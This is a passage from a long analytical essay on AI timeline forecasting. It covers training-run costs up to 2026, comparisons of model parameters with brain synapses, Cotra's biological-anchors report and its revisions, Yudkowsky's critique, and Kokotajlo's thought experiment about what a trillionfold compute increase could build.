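Jones still believed in the overhang, but thought he had underestimated how hard it is to convince the people who control large budgets. He added that he was "not unhappy about this". He had also wrongly assumed that his own turn to AI safety was typical. It began within days of the GPT-3 paper, and his diary first mentions "AI anxiety" on 3 June 2020. He had come to think that much existing safety research suited a hypothetical kind of AI better than the kind companies were building.

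Readers had warned him that companies do not always spend what they can afford. One pointed to the car industry, whose managers had long been able to see that electric cars were the future but had barely changed course. Forum moderators worried that the essay might encourage a race, but they promoted it anyway, partly because they thought many people in machine learning already held its view.

The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, started the race at the end of 2022. Branwen calls it a "Sputnik moment". In May 2022 he had predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and in his later notes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he calls this his most important wrong prediction. After ChatGPT's success, Google's chief executive ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and build a competitor. Jones had thought GPT-3 already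 had obvious economic value, but executives were convinced only when large numbers of the public began using such a model.

His arithmetic therefore gave the earliest possible date for a hundredfold run, but he treated it as the likely date. People who shortened their timelines because of the unspent money still moved them in the right direction. The hundredfold increase took between two and a half and four and a half years, while cheaper chips alone would have taken about 13.

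### Spending up to 2026

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so the figures are outside estimates. The news site AlgeriaTech cites estimates of $78 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it cost more than $100 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the most expensive run to date, in 2023 dollars. Poleg includes only part of the hardware's purchase price, in proportion to how long the run used it, so his figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

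| Training run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | $1.65 million to $5 million |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $78 million to over $100 million |
| Large runs at the leading companies, 2025 | $300 million to $500 million each |
| Most expensive run up to July 2026 | hundreds of millions, about ten times GPT-4 |
| Jones's hundredfold run, as priced in 2020 | $1 billion |

GPT-4's training cost about $340 to $430 per petaflop-day, less than half of Jones's $1,000 but more than ten times his floor of $25. Partly because of this lower price, developers passed a hundred times GPT-3's compute without, as far as outsiders can tell, spending Jones's billion dollars on a run, though they may be close. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and quoted Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, as expecting runs to cost nearly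 that much in 2024.

The price of a single run also leaves out most of what a developer spends to produce a model. In 2020 a reader objected that researchers train a model many times with different settings, and Branwen answered that OpenAI had trained the full GPT-3 only once, because the scaling laws let it plan from small experiments. But Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs made up about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Jones's $1 billion would therefore pay for a final run, but probably not for the work needed to make it succeed.

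Total spending, however, has far exceeded the figures in Jones's essay. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend $1 billion in less than half a day. Their full-year forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion. The three companies in Jones's comparison account for almost $600 billion of that, about ten times the $60 billion he had assumed. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) called their spending "monstrous" and demand for AI hot.

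A $500 million training run is less than a thousandth of the four companies' capital spending for 2026, although GPT-3 was a far smaller share of the budgets Jones looked at. By his reasoning there is still an overhang, since a company could in principle use much more of its hardware for one run. But companies also need those chips to serve customers and to do the experiments that make a large run worth attempting.

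Jones's upper limit was $1 trillion for a single model. Nobody has spent close to that on one, but a single company can now plan spending on that scale. Alphabet, Google's parent, listed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031 in its filing for the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

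## GPT-3's parameters compared with the brain's synapses

Company budgets limited the size of a model, but Jones's figures didn't show how large a model would have to be to amount to AGI. Several writers used the human brain for comparison because it was the only general intelligence anyone could measure. A synapse is a junction through which one nerve cell passes signals to another, and experience makes it stronger or weaker. A parameter plays much the same role in an artificial network, usually setting how strongly one unit affects the next. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, so by this count GPT-3 was about 600 to 6,000 times too small.

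In 2020 that gap looked small. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which had come out fifteen months earlier. At that rate of growth, the largest model would have matched the lower estimate of the brain's synapse count around the start of 2022 and the higher one later that year. Even tenfold growth a year would have closed the gap by 2023 or 2024.

### Bees, mice and people

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, has about 10^8 parameters, while a honeybee has about 10^9 synapses. Kokotajlo was surprised to learn this, and compared playing against AlphaStar to playing against "a tiny game-playing insect". If a network with a tenth as many parameters as a bee has synapses could beat nearly all human players, the weaknesses of earlier AI were poor evidence about what a network ten million times larger could do.

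Karnofsky placed GPT-3 somewhat below a mouse, which has about a trillion synapses, and most large models from before 2020 nearer to a honeybee. He thought this explained how AI could have been unimpressive ten years earlier and still fall far short of people, yet might transform the world within 15 years. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, examined the honeybee comparison and found that AI systems could apparently match the most impressive honeybee abilities he could pin down, using about a thousandth of the compute. Karnofsky pointed out that a bee does many more kinds of things than those systems do. There is no agreed way to rank a bee that finds its way home against a program that plays one game, so it is easy to make such a scale fit whatever AI can do at the time.

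Kokotajlo also stressed the "curious coincidence" that Branwen's rough extrapolation for human-level word prediction, about 10^30 FLOP, was about what he thought training a brain-sized transformer would take. Agreement between two unrelated methods would be good evidence for both, but Finnveden's corrections had already left Branwen's figure uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

### How much the brain computes

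A count of synapses doesn't measure how much computation each one performs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to match the brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One adds up the computation done by the brain's parts, and another scales up from a small piece of the brain, such as the retina, that computers can imitate. The other two derive limits from the brain's energy use and from how fast its parts communicate.

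A synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and reproducing the signal's effect takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives a central estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. The brain has about a thousand times more synapses than nerve cells, so simulating what happens inside each cell would change the total only if it took about a thousand times more computation than simulating a signal at a synapse.

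Carlsmith estimated that the brain's ordinary signalling and learning take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on the brain needing more than 10^21. He also addressed the usual objection, that the brain is so poorly understood that it could be doing much more computation. He examined many ways it might do so and found most of them implausible.

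Forecasters had used such figures before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra explained that a computer powerful enough to run the brain's program is no use until somebody finds the program, and that the search may take far more computation than running it.

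### The cost of training a brain-sized network

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* estimated the cost of that search, treating it as the training of a neural network:

training compute ≈ compute per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

She assumed a network that does 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times as much computation as the brain. A transformative system might manage with somewhat less ability than a person, which she thought could cut the computation needed by a factor of ten. But engineers usually do worse than evolution at first, and she estimated that this would raise it by about a factor of a hundred. Cameras, for instance, are still bulkier and costlier than eyes of the same sharpness.

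She took the number of examples from the scaling laws, which gave a median of about 22 trillion for a network of this size. The time per example is the task's horizon, which Shah later used in his calculation about transfer. Each second of horizon adds about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so the total is about 10^31 for a horizon of half a minute, about 10^34 for nine hours, and about 10^37 for a year.

Cotra gave these three versions most of the weight and also included other estimates based on biology. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she put the chance that all of the estimates were far too low at 10%.

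| Yardstick | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one brain computes by about age 30 | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, very long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
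| Everything animal brains computed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The combined distribution had a median near 10^35 FLOP and spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. At the price Cotra assumed for 2020, 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the median run would have cost a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. She then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

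Although the report's median date was 2052, it moved some people towards earlier dates. In the AXRP interview, Cotra described opinion as artificially split between people who expected AGI any day because computers had caught up with the brain and people who thought deep learning was decades short of it. Her calculation covered the years in between. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If she had found no such case within 30 years, she would have favoured slower work, such as reaching secondary-school students, over work with the machine learning researchers of the day.

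### Where synapses and parameters differ

The simplest objection is that parameters and synapses are different things. GPT-3 uses each parameter once per token, which takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. A person speaks about 3.5 tokens a second, so GPT-3 would need around 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per second to match that speed, roughly 800 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. That ratio is within the range found by comparing the number of parameters with the number of synapses, so accounting for how often each is used changes little.

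What the synapses and parameters do matters more. Much of the brain controls movement and processes the senses, and GPT-3 could neither move nor sense. In the comments under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision of her forecast, one reader guessed that GPT-3 corresponded to at most a tenth of the brain, the parts concerned with language. That guess would shrink the gap at least tenfold. Differences in learning suggest a wider gap. Synapses keep changing while the brain works, whereas GPT-3's parameters stay fixed after training, and the same reader noted that people learn to outperform language models from only a few billion tokens' worth of words.

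The lifetime yardstick shows that matching the brain's computation may mean little. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. GPT-3's training took a third of the brain's total, and GPT-4's took an estimated 20 times that total. GPT-4 still could not do the full range of a 30-year-old's work, so people evidently learn with far less computation or start with much that evolution has already built in. Cotra had given this yardstick a weight of only 5%.

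In his essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Kokotajlo answered a broader version of the objection, the common view that the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient that a simple network could not match it even at the same size. He replied that a sceptic in 1900 could have made the same argument about birds and flying machines. Evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs, he argued, whether or not a crude one would work. The first aeroplanes came once engines were light and powerful enough, long before anybody could build a wing like a bird's. He concluded that the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build.

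This refutes a bad argument for long timelines but only weakly supports short ones. Engineers working on flight could identify the quantities that mattered, such as an engine's power-to-weight ratio. Nobody had shown that parameter count is such a quantity for intelligence, and the lifetime calculation suggests that total training compute is not the only one.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach of forecasting AGI from comparisons with the brain in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, later forecasters and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge, and that forecasters can graph only the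 first. In his view, we can learn from the brain how much compute evolution's design needs, but engineers will use a different design. He compared this with the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts, because nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can be supplied with 20 watts.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late because he expected researchers to find more efficient methods long before anybody could afford the computation she described. She had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. At that rate, Yudkowsky argued, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to produce a professional-level Go player with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of a decade later. He found this absurd, because new methods often achieve what old ones could not with any practical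 amount of compute. He also cited a rule, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 forecast of about 2050 did.

Karnofsky defended the report as a way of bounding the date of AGI. He read Cotra as estimating when developers could afford to build it by training a brain-sized network on trillions of long tasks, not as predicting that they would use this method. A better method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defense, and argued that the bound holds only if the expensive method would work. He suspected that a GPT-style network enlarged to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He conceded some inconsistency in calling the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late, but explained that he learned almost nothing from the biology and thought the dates were too late because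 of his own view of AI.

By early 2026 the evidence supported Cotra's method against Yudkowsky's objections, but it also supported his view that AGI would come sooner than she forecast. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that AI methods had not changed enough to break the framework, and that progress had followed growth in compute and steady improvements in algorithms. Nobody has run the exact experiment Yudkowsky described, which was to train a GPT-style network of 10^14 parameters. But models built on GPT's basic design, with reinforcement learning added, have gone far beyond GPT-4.

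Alexander traced Cotra's late date mainly to her estimate that algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed for a task 1.3-fold a year, far below the threefold that Epoch AI later measured. She had relied on a study which found that the compute needed to match an early image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because image classification is a narrow task that many people work on directly. Epoch AI's figure, together with faster growth in raw compute, raised the annual growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold. Going from GPT-3 to 10^35 FLOP, an increase of 11.5 orders of magnitude, takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster. Cotra's median was later still because she expected growth in spending to slow down. When John Crox put the measured figures into an updated version of her model,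 it gave AGI in 2030.

Nostalgebraist had complained in 2022 that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, which was close to the main problem. But the correction does not test the brain comparison. The rerun gives 2030 only if about 10^35 FLOP, using 2020 methods, is enough for AGI.

### Chinchilla and the meaning of size

Chinchilla outperformed a much larger model, which was a problem for anyone who estimated ability from the number of parameters. A reader of Cotra's update argued that the brain might be larger than its abilities require. An animal can double its learning data only by living twice as long or taking in signals twice as fast, so evolution may have added synapses to make up for limited experience. An AI system can train on the equivalent of thousands of years of reading, so it might reach human ability with a network much smaller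 than the brain.

Cotra drew a nearly opposite conclusion, because her forecast started from a network of fixed size, and Chinchilla's scaling rule requires more text at that size than the 0.8th-power rule she had used. Under Chinchilla's rule, a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the size Shah had assumed, would need about 6 × 10^15 tokens, nearly 2,000 times the 3.2 trillion that nostalgebraist estimated were publicly available. Another reader thought it strange that a more efficient way to train would push AGI further away. It does so only if the network has to be brain-sized, and Chinchilla is a reason to drop that assumption.

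The same correction weakens the coincidence Kokotajlo noted. Branwen's figure for human-level prediction is a training run of 7 × 10^29 FLOP. A run of that size would train a network of about 5 × 10^15 parameters under the 2020 recipe, or about 8 × 10^13 under Chinchilla's. The first count is above the range for the brain and the second is just below it, so how closely human-level prediction coincides with brain size depends on the training recipe.

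A third reader argued that size matters for a different reason. A small network trained for longer may match a large one on what both have learned, but the large one learns faster from new data, and the reader thought quick learning is what makes a person generally intelligent. This fits the finding that larger GPT models gained more from examples, but it doesn't show how large a network AGI would need.

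### Parameter counts after GPT-3

In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. The figure matched a common estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, and it spread for more than a year, often with a drawing of a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4. Altman dismissed the rumour in January 2023. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but the most widely repeated outside estimate is about 1.8 trillion parameters.

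Open models, whose sizes anyone can check, have grown far more slowly than the 2020 trend implied. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, has about a trillion, as does its January 2026 successor, Kimi K2.5. These were among the largest open models of their time. They have about as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, and about a hundredth of the lower estimate for a person's synapses.

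Even that overstates how much of the network is active at any moment. These models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many sections. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, less than a fifth of what GPT-3 used. Yudkowsky used this technique in 2021 to illustrate how training a large network in pieces might let developers avoid the costs Cotra had estimated, although he did not expect the technique to succeed.

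Companies don't disclose the sizes of their closed models, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra roughly guessed that a frontier model might use 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, close to GPT-3's figure. She put a ten-year-old's brain at 10^15 FLOP per second. Anthropic's Claude Fable had just finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. She thought a ten-year-old would need about as long, and that Claude had learned the game with much less computation. At 100 tokens per second, the model would use one twenty-fifth as much computation per second as the child's brain.

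Karnofsky had proposed a test of this kind in 2021. If AI models turned out to be more capable than animals with similar-sized brains, he wrote, forecasters were probably overestimating how large a model they needed. Models with about as many parameters as a mouse brain has synapses now write large programs and prove theorems, but they lack things a mouse has, such as a body it can steer through an unfamiliar building. AGI here means the ability to do intellectual work, and the test suggests that this doesn't require a network the size of a human brain. Forecasters who expected models of that size within a few years were wrong about size, and anyone who waited for such models before expecting AI to do hard intellectual work would have waited too long.

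### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own forecast earlier, mostly for reasons unrelated to the brain. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and put 15% on its arrival by 2030.

Her most important change was to lower the bar for what the system had to do. She had imagined a system that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because faster AI progress would soon produce the rest. That requires a smaller model and shorter tasks. The system could also do without a person's ability to learn new skills quickly, which was her main reason for expecting long horizons. She therefore gave explicit weight to a brain-sized network trained with about the compute of a pure language model, at a horizon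 of one second. By the arithmetic above, that takes about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 500,000 times less than her old median.

She had other reasons to expect AGI sooner. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. She had treated research progress as a fixed trend, although profitable AI would attract more investment and might speed up the research. Deep learning had also gone two years without stalling, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. Chinchilla moved her forecast slightly later, as did the slow arrival of commercial products.

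She admitted that the brain had been little help in judging recent progress. Her framework could compare GPT-3 with a mouse, but to predict how well GPT-3 could program, she would have had to ask how well mice would code if people had bred them for it over millennia. She also suspected that she was revising her forecast too slowly because a large change would make her earlier one look unreasonable, though she noted that most of her friends expected AGI soon.

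*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later forum post, argues that Open Philanthropy let poorly founded long timelines guide its funding, and gives Cotra's median forecast as the prime example. One reader replied by asking whether her critics valued Kokotajlo's work on short timelines, which he had built on her framework.

By 2026 Cotra was basing her forecasts on what AI systems did rather than on the physical makeup of the brain. At METR she works with time horizons, which measure a task's length by how long a human expert would take to complete it. In March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January software forecasts already looked much too conservative. By August she judged that AI was reaching the milestones she had set for the year 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, but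 AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for a hundred guests.

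## What a trillion times more compute could build

Cotra's median estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI was about 10^35 FLOP, a number that is hard to grasp intuitively. In March 2021, Kokotajlo tried to make it easier to understand. He had read her report many times and collected his disagreements with it. Most of them hardly changed the forecast date, so he wrote only about the one that changed it a great deal.

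In his thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom then happens with the same people and ideas. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took very roughly 10^23 FLOP, so in this scenario DeepMind and OpenAI make something with 10^35 instead. Ordinary research projects go from about 10^20 FLOP to 10^32.

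Kokotajlo asked what AI projects could build in that world, and how likely it was that transformative AI would appear there by the end of 2020. That probability equals the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough to build transformative AI with 2020's ideas, which is a point on Cotra's distribution. To keep the two equal, he told readers to ignore side effects, such as people taking AI safety more seriously after a visit from a fairy.

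Everyone in the debate could agree that some amount of compute would be enough, because a blind search through possible networks would eventually find an intelligent one. They disagreed about whether a large but not too large amount would do, and 10^35 FLOP made that amount specific. Kokotajlo suggested that anyone who found 10^35 obviously sufficient consider 10^29 instead, and that anyone who found it obviously too little consider 10^41. Nobody in the discussion expected a real run of 10^35 FLOP soon. One commenter calculated that such a run would use nearly three times the electricity the world generates in a year, even if each operation erased a million bits at the minimum energy physically possible.

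### Five projects for 10^35 FLOP

Kokotajlo gave five answers and asked readers to imagine experts carrying out each one. The AI researcher Connor Leahy had suggested two of them, Skunkworks and Neuromorph.

OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, which gives it about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. Larger networks seemed to need no more practice than small ones to reach the same level, so Kokotajlo estimated that OmegaStar could match AlphaStar at StarCraft with 10^30 FLOP or less. Giving it as much practice on each of the roughly 30,000 games sold on Steam would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which he rounded to 10^34. He hoped that a network this large would pick up general skills instead of learning each game separately. It could use the remaining compute to predict text and video from the internet and to talk to billions of people as a chatbot. Some of the people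 he consulted worried that such a large network might train badly.

Amp(GPT-7), where "Amp" is short for amplification, starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters, over half a million times as many as GPT-3, trained on 10^17 tokens of text, audio and video. Users then write a library of small functions, each a prompt. One breaks a vague question into precise ones, another rates how plausible a statement is, and another searches the web. Larger functions call smaller ones. A fact-checker, for instance, would split an article into paragraphs, extract the claims, write a search query for each and compare the results. Kokotajlo imagined combining functions into a "bureaucracy" that makes plans, acts on them and leaves notes for itself. He would then run 50,000 of these bureaucracies, copy and vary the most successful, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

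Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is for people who suspect that deep learning lacks some ingredient that evolution found. It would evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world. Cotra had estimated the compute needed to repeat evolution by assuming 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, with brains about the size of a nematode worm's. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP per second for a billion years, or about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The project therefore has to be about a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo would start with large-brained land animals, which might save one or two OOMs, let creatures grow big brains with few resources, and let parents pass on what they had learned. He would also breed directly for intelligence, for example by scattering monoliths that hand out food to creatures that solve puzzles. Deliberate breeding produced dogs far faster than wolves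 evolved. However, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier estimated that repeating evolution would take between 10^38 and 10^51 FLOP, and at the top of that range he would need to save 16 OOMs instead of six.

Skunkworks uses the compute for engineering. Around 2006 a NASA spacecraft flew with antennas that an evolutionary program had designed by repeatedly altering and simulating a design. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair a contractor had designed in the usual way. With a trillion times more compute, engineers could use a million times more compute for each simulation and try 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo was not sure this would be a big deal, but thought it might help people design nanomachines and would make it easier for small states to build weapons of mass destruction.

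Neuromorph would simulate brains. Scanners in 2020 could not record a brain in enough detail to copy a particular person, so the project would copy what it could, fill in the rest with random but biologically plausible detail, and run the result for a simulated year. This would probably produce gibberish at first, so the project would adjust the simulation and try again, 100,000 brains at a time for 100,000 generations, until some of the brains learned.

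| Project | Compute as Kokotajlo counted it |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 10^34 FLOP for the games, the rest for text, video and conversation |
| Amp(GPT-7) | 10^34 to train the model, about 10^35 for the search |
| Crystal Nights | 10^35, about a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution |
| Skunkworks | a trillion times an ordinary engineering simulation, with no total in FLOP |
| Neuromorph | 10^35, from 10^10 runs of 10^25 each |

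### Checking two of the budgets

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-7 takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP, which is most of the budget rather than a tenth. The estimate for the search that follows is further off. Each bureaucracy makes 10^8 calls to the model, which Kokotajlo treats as three years of thought at one call a second. Running 50,000 bureaucracies for 50,000 generations takes 2.5 × 10^17 calls. He multiplied that by six operations for each of the 10^17 parameters and got 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP.

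A commenter pointed out that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token but running a model takes only two, which lowers the total to 5 × 10^34. The commenter also noted that the calculation allows only one token per call, while a function that reads a paragraph and writes a search query needs many more. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search takes 5 × 10^37 FLOP, 500 times the entire budget. Each generation takes 10^33, so the 4 × 10^34 left over from training would cover 40 generations instead of 50,000.

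The plan is easy to repair by running each bureaucracy for a subjective day instead of three years. Each would then make 86,400 calls, and all 50,000 generations would take about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, which just fits the available compute. Nobody knows whether a day is long enough to tell a good bureaucracy from a bad one.

The compute estimate for Neuromorph holds up better. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed set of equations for how a nerve cell fires, takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second for each cell. A brain has about 10^11 cells, so simulating one takes about 10^17 FLOP per second, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a year of activity. Kokotajlo rounded this up to 10^25. The 10^10 runs therefore take between 4 × 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP, which is within the budget. Time is a tighter constraint than compute, because each generation has to wait for the one before. To get through 100,000 generations in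 the five years of the story, the computers would have to simulate a year of brain activity in about 26 minutes.

### What an answer does to the date

Kokotajlo calculated how Cotra's forecast changes if the probability below 10^35 FLOP rises from 50% to 80% and nothing else changes. He kept the shape of the distribution on either side of that line, which multiplies every probability below 10^35 by 1.6 and every probability above it by 0.4. The 30% mark in Cotra's forecast, which fell a little after 2040, then becomes the 48% mark, so the median moves there from about 2050.

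He thought this understated the change. The method leaves a cliff at 10^35, where the probability per order of magnitude drops to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and there is no reason for a real distribution to have a cliff exactly there. A smoother curve with 80% of its probability below 10^35 would start falling before that point, so more of its probability would lie at lower amounts of compute and the median would come even earlier. For comparison, he replaced Cotra's pace of chip improvement with the faster long-run historical pace, which moved her median only to about 2045.

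Small differences in the answer matter a lot at these levels. Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, later put 65% on 12 orders of magnitude more compute being enough for advanced AI that can plan and understand its strategic position, and 25% on six. Kokotajlo inferred that Carlsmith would put 50% on about ten. He entered that figure in a published model of AI takeoff and got a 50% chance of what he called the singularity by 2033.

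### Ninety per cent, then eighty

Kokotajlo's own answer was 90%. His unadjusted view was 99%, because he could hardly think of a plausible way for all five projects and everything else people might try to fail, but he lowered it out of caution and respect for other people's judgement. He ran a poll under the essay and expected many answers between 10% and 50%, but nearly everyone who voted agreed with him. The voters were people who had chosen to read a long essay on the subject, so they weren't a random sample of AI researchers.

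He then looked for people who disagreed and lowered his answer to 80%. He gave a 15% chance that the scaling laws would break in a way that ruined the big trained networks, and a 30% chance that the other projects would then fail too, so he subtracted about five points. He subtracted another ten for the possibility that Cotra's horizon framework is close to a strict law of learning. In that case 12 OOMs more compute would produce impressive chatbots, but training a system to do long tasks would take far more. He took off a final five points for things he had not thought of, including a shortage of data.

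Some people told him they shared his intuition but halved their confidence because technology usually turns out harder than it looks. He rejected that correction because he thought the biases in the other direction, such as the wish to sound respectable and not weird, were probably stronger. He also gave little weight to academic scientists' opinions or to financial markets.

The calculation treats the failure of the other projects as independent of the failure of a giant GPT, a weakness he did not discuss. Those who doubt that a giant GPT would amount to much often have a general reason, for instance that people don't understand intelligence well enough to recognise or train it, and that reason would also count against simulated evolution and simulated brains.

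### Inputs without outcomes

In his review, nostalgebraist liked the essay's question much more than its answers. Forecasters usually imagine a system and ask how much compute it would need. They assume that the system is a sensible use of that compute, but there may be an easier way to get the same result. Starting from the compute reveals the easier ways, and he said the essay changed how he read Cotra's report.

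He complained that the five examples describe the inputs and leave the reader to guess the results. He thought Skunkworks amounted to saying that more compute would presumably help with engineering simulations. He made the same point about Amp(GPT-7) by describing a smaller version. With about as much compute as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, somebody could already have evolved 1,600 bureaucracies built on GPT-3 over 1,600 generations, each running for a subjective day, but nobody had bothered to. He wanted to know what 50,000 generations would be enough to achieve that 1,600 would not.

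Kokotajlo conceded that he could have argued the point but had not. He could have said, for example, that AlphaStar is better than nearly all people at StarCraft, so OmegaStar should be better at all games. He left such arguments out partly to save space and partly because he hoped readers would attack particular designs, which he could then defend. He was also uneasy about sketching AGI designs in public. He had chosen 12 orders of magnitude instead of six to make the essay less like a recipe, and he did not want to argue forcefully that the designs would work.

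This is a reasonable excuse, but it means the essay mostly elicits an intuition, as Kokotajlo himself described it. A reader unmoved by the five projects will find little in it to change their mind. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how OmegaStar or GPT-7 would transform anything. Kokotajlo answered that training on such varied tasks would reward planning and an understanding of one's own situation, and that the resulting systems could automate much of the economy and speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman did not really disagree, but said he would struggle to explain how it would happen.

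Part of the story has since happened at a much smaller scale. The coding agents that companies use in 2026 can fairly be described as language models that call tools, break jobs into parts and write notes to themselves, and nobody needed 10^17 parameters to build one. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, which is close to the idea behind OmegaStar. Two of the five projects therefore pointed in the right direction. I know of no public evidence that evolving creatures in a virtual world or searching through random brains were also steps in the right direction.

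### A worm for three dollars

Shah objected that if Neuromorph could find an intelligent brain, somebody should already have done the same for the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. Simulating the worm for a day at 1.2 million FLOP per second per cell takes 3 × 10^13 FLOP. A search over 100 generations of 100 worms takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost about $3 at the time.

Kokotajlo agreed that Neuromorph was the least likely of his five projects to succeed, though he still put it above 50%. He thought worms might be harder to imitate, per neuron, than people. Every *C. elegans* has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could give each one its own instructions. The human genome is far too small to do that for 10^11 neurons and must rely on general rules. He also suspected that worm researchers wanted to get the biology right and had little interest in a search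 that only found something wormlike.

Even if worms were a hundred times harder, Shah argued, the search would cost only $300. Researchers had used a genetic algorithm to fit a simulated worm in 2005, so they had at least considered this kind of search. His deeper doubt, which did not depend on worms, was that anyone who actually started Neuromorph would have to decide how to wire the cells together and connect them to their inputs, and would discover dozens of other choices that the sketch leaves open. He thought a few of these would be very hard, and that nobody could tell which without trying. Kokotajlo replied that he had heard that neural networks "want to work", so he expected a rough design to do at least as well as an ordinary network of the same size.

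They discussed a bet, but neither wanted to read the worm literature to settle it. A former neuroscientist in the same thread was quite confident that existing brain simulations would work with 12 more orders of magnitude of compute. Shah's objection about unforeseen details seems to me stronger against Neuromorph, which has to reproduce a system that nobody fully understands, than against Amp(GPT-7), since people had already built GPT-3 and knew most of the details.

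### What 12 orders of magnitude imply about six

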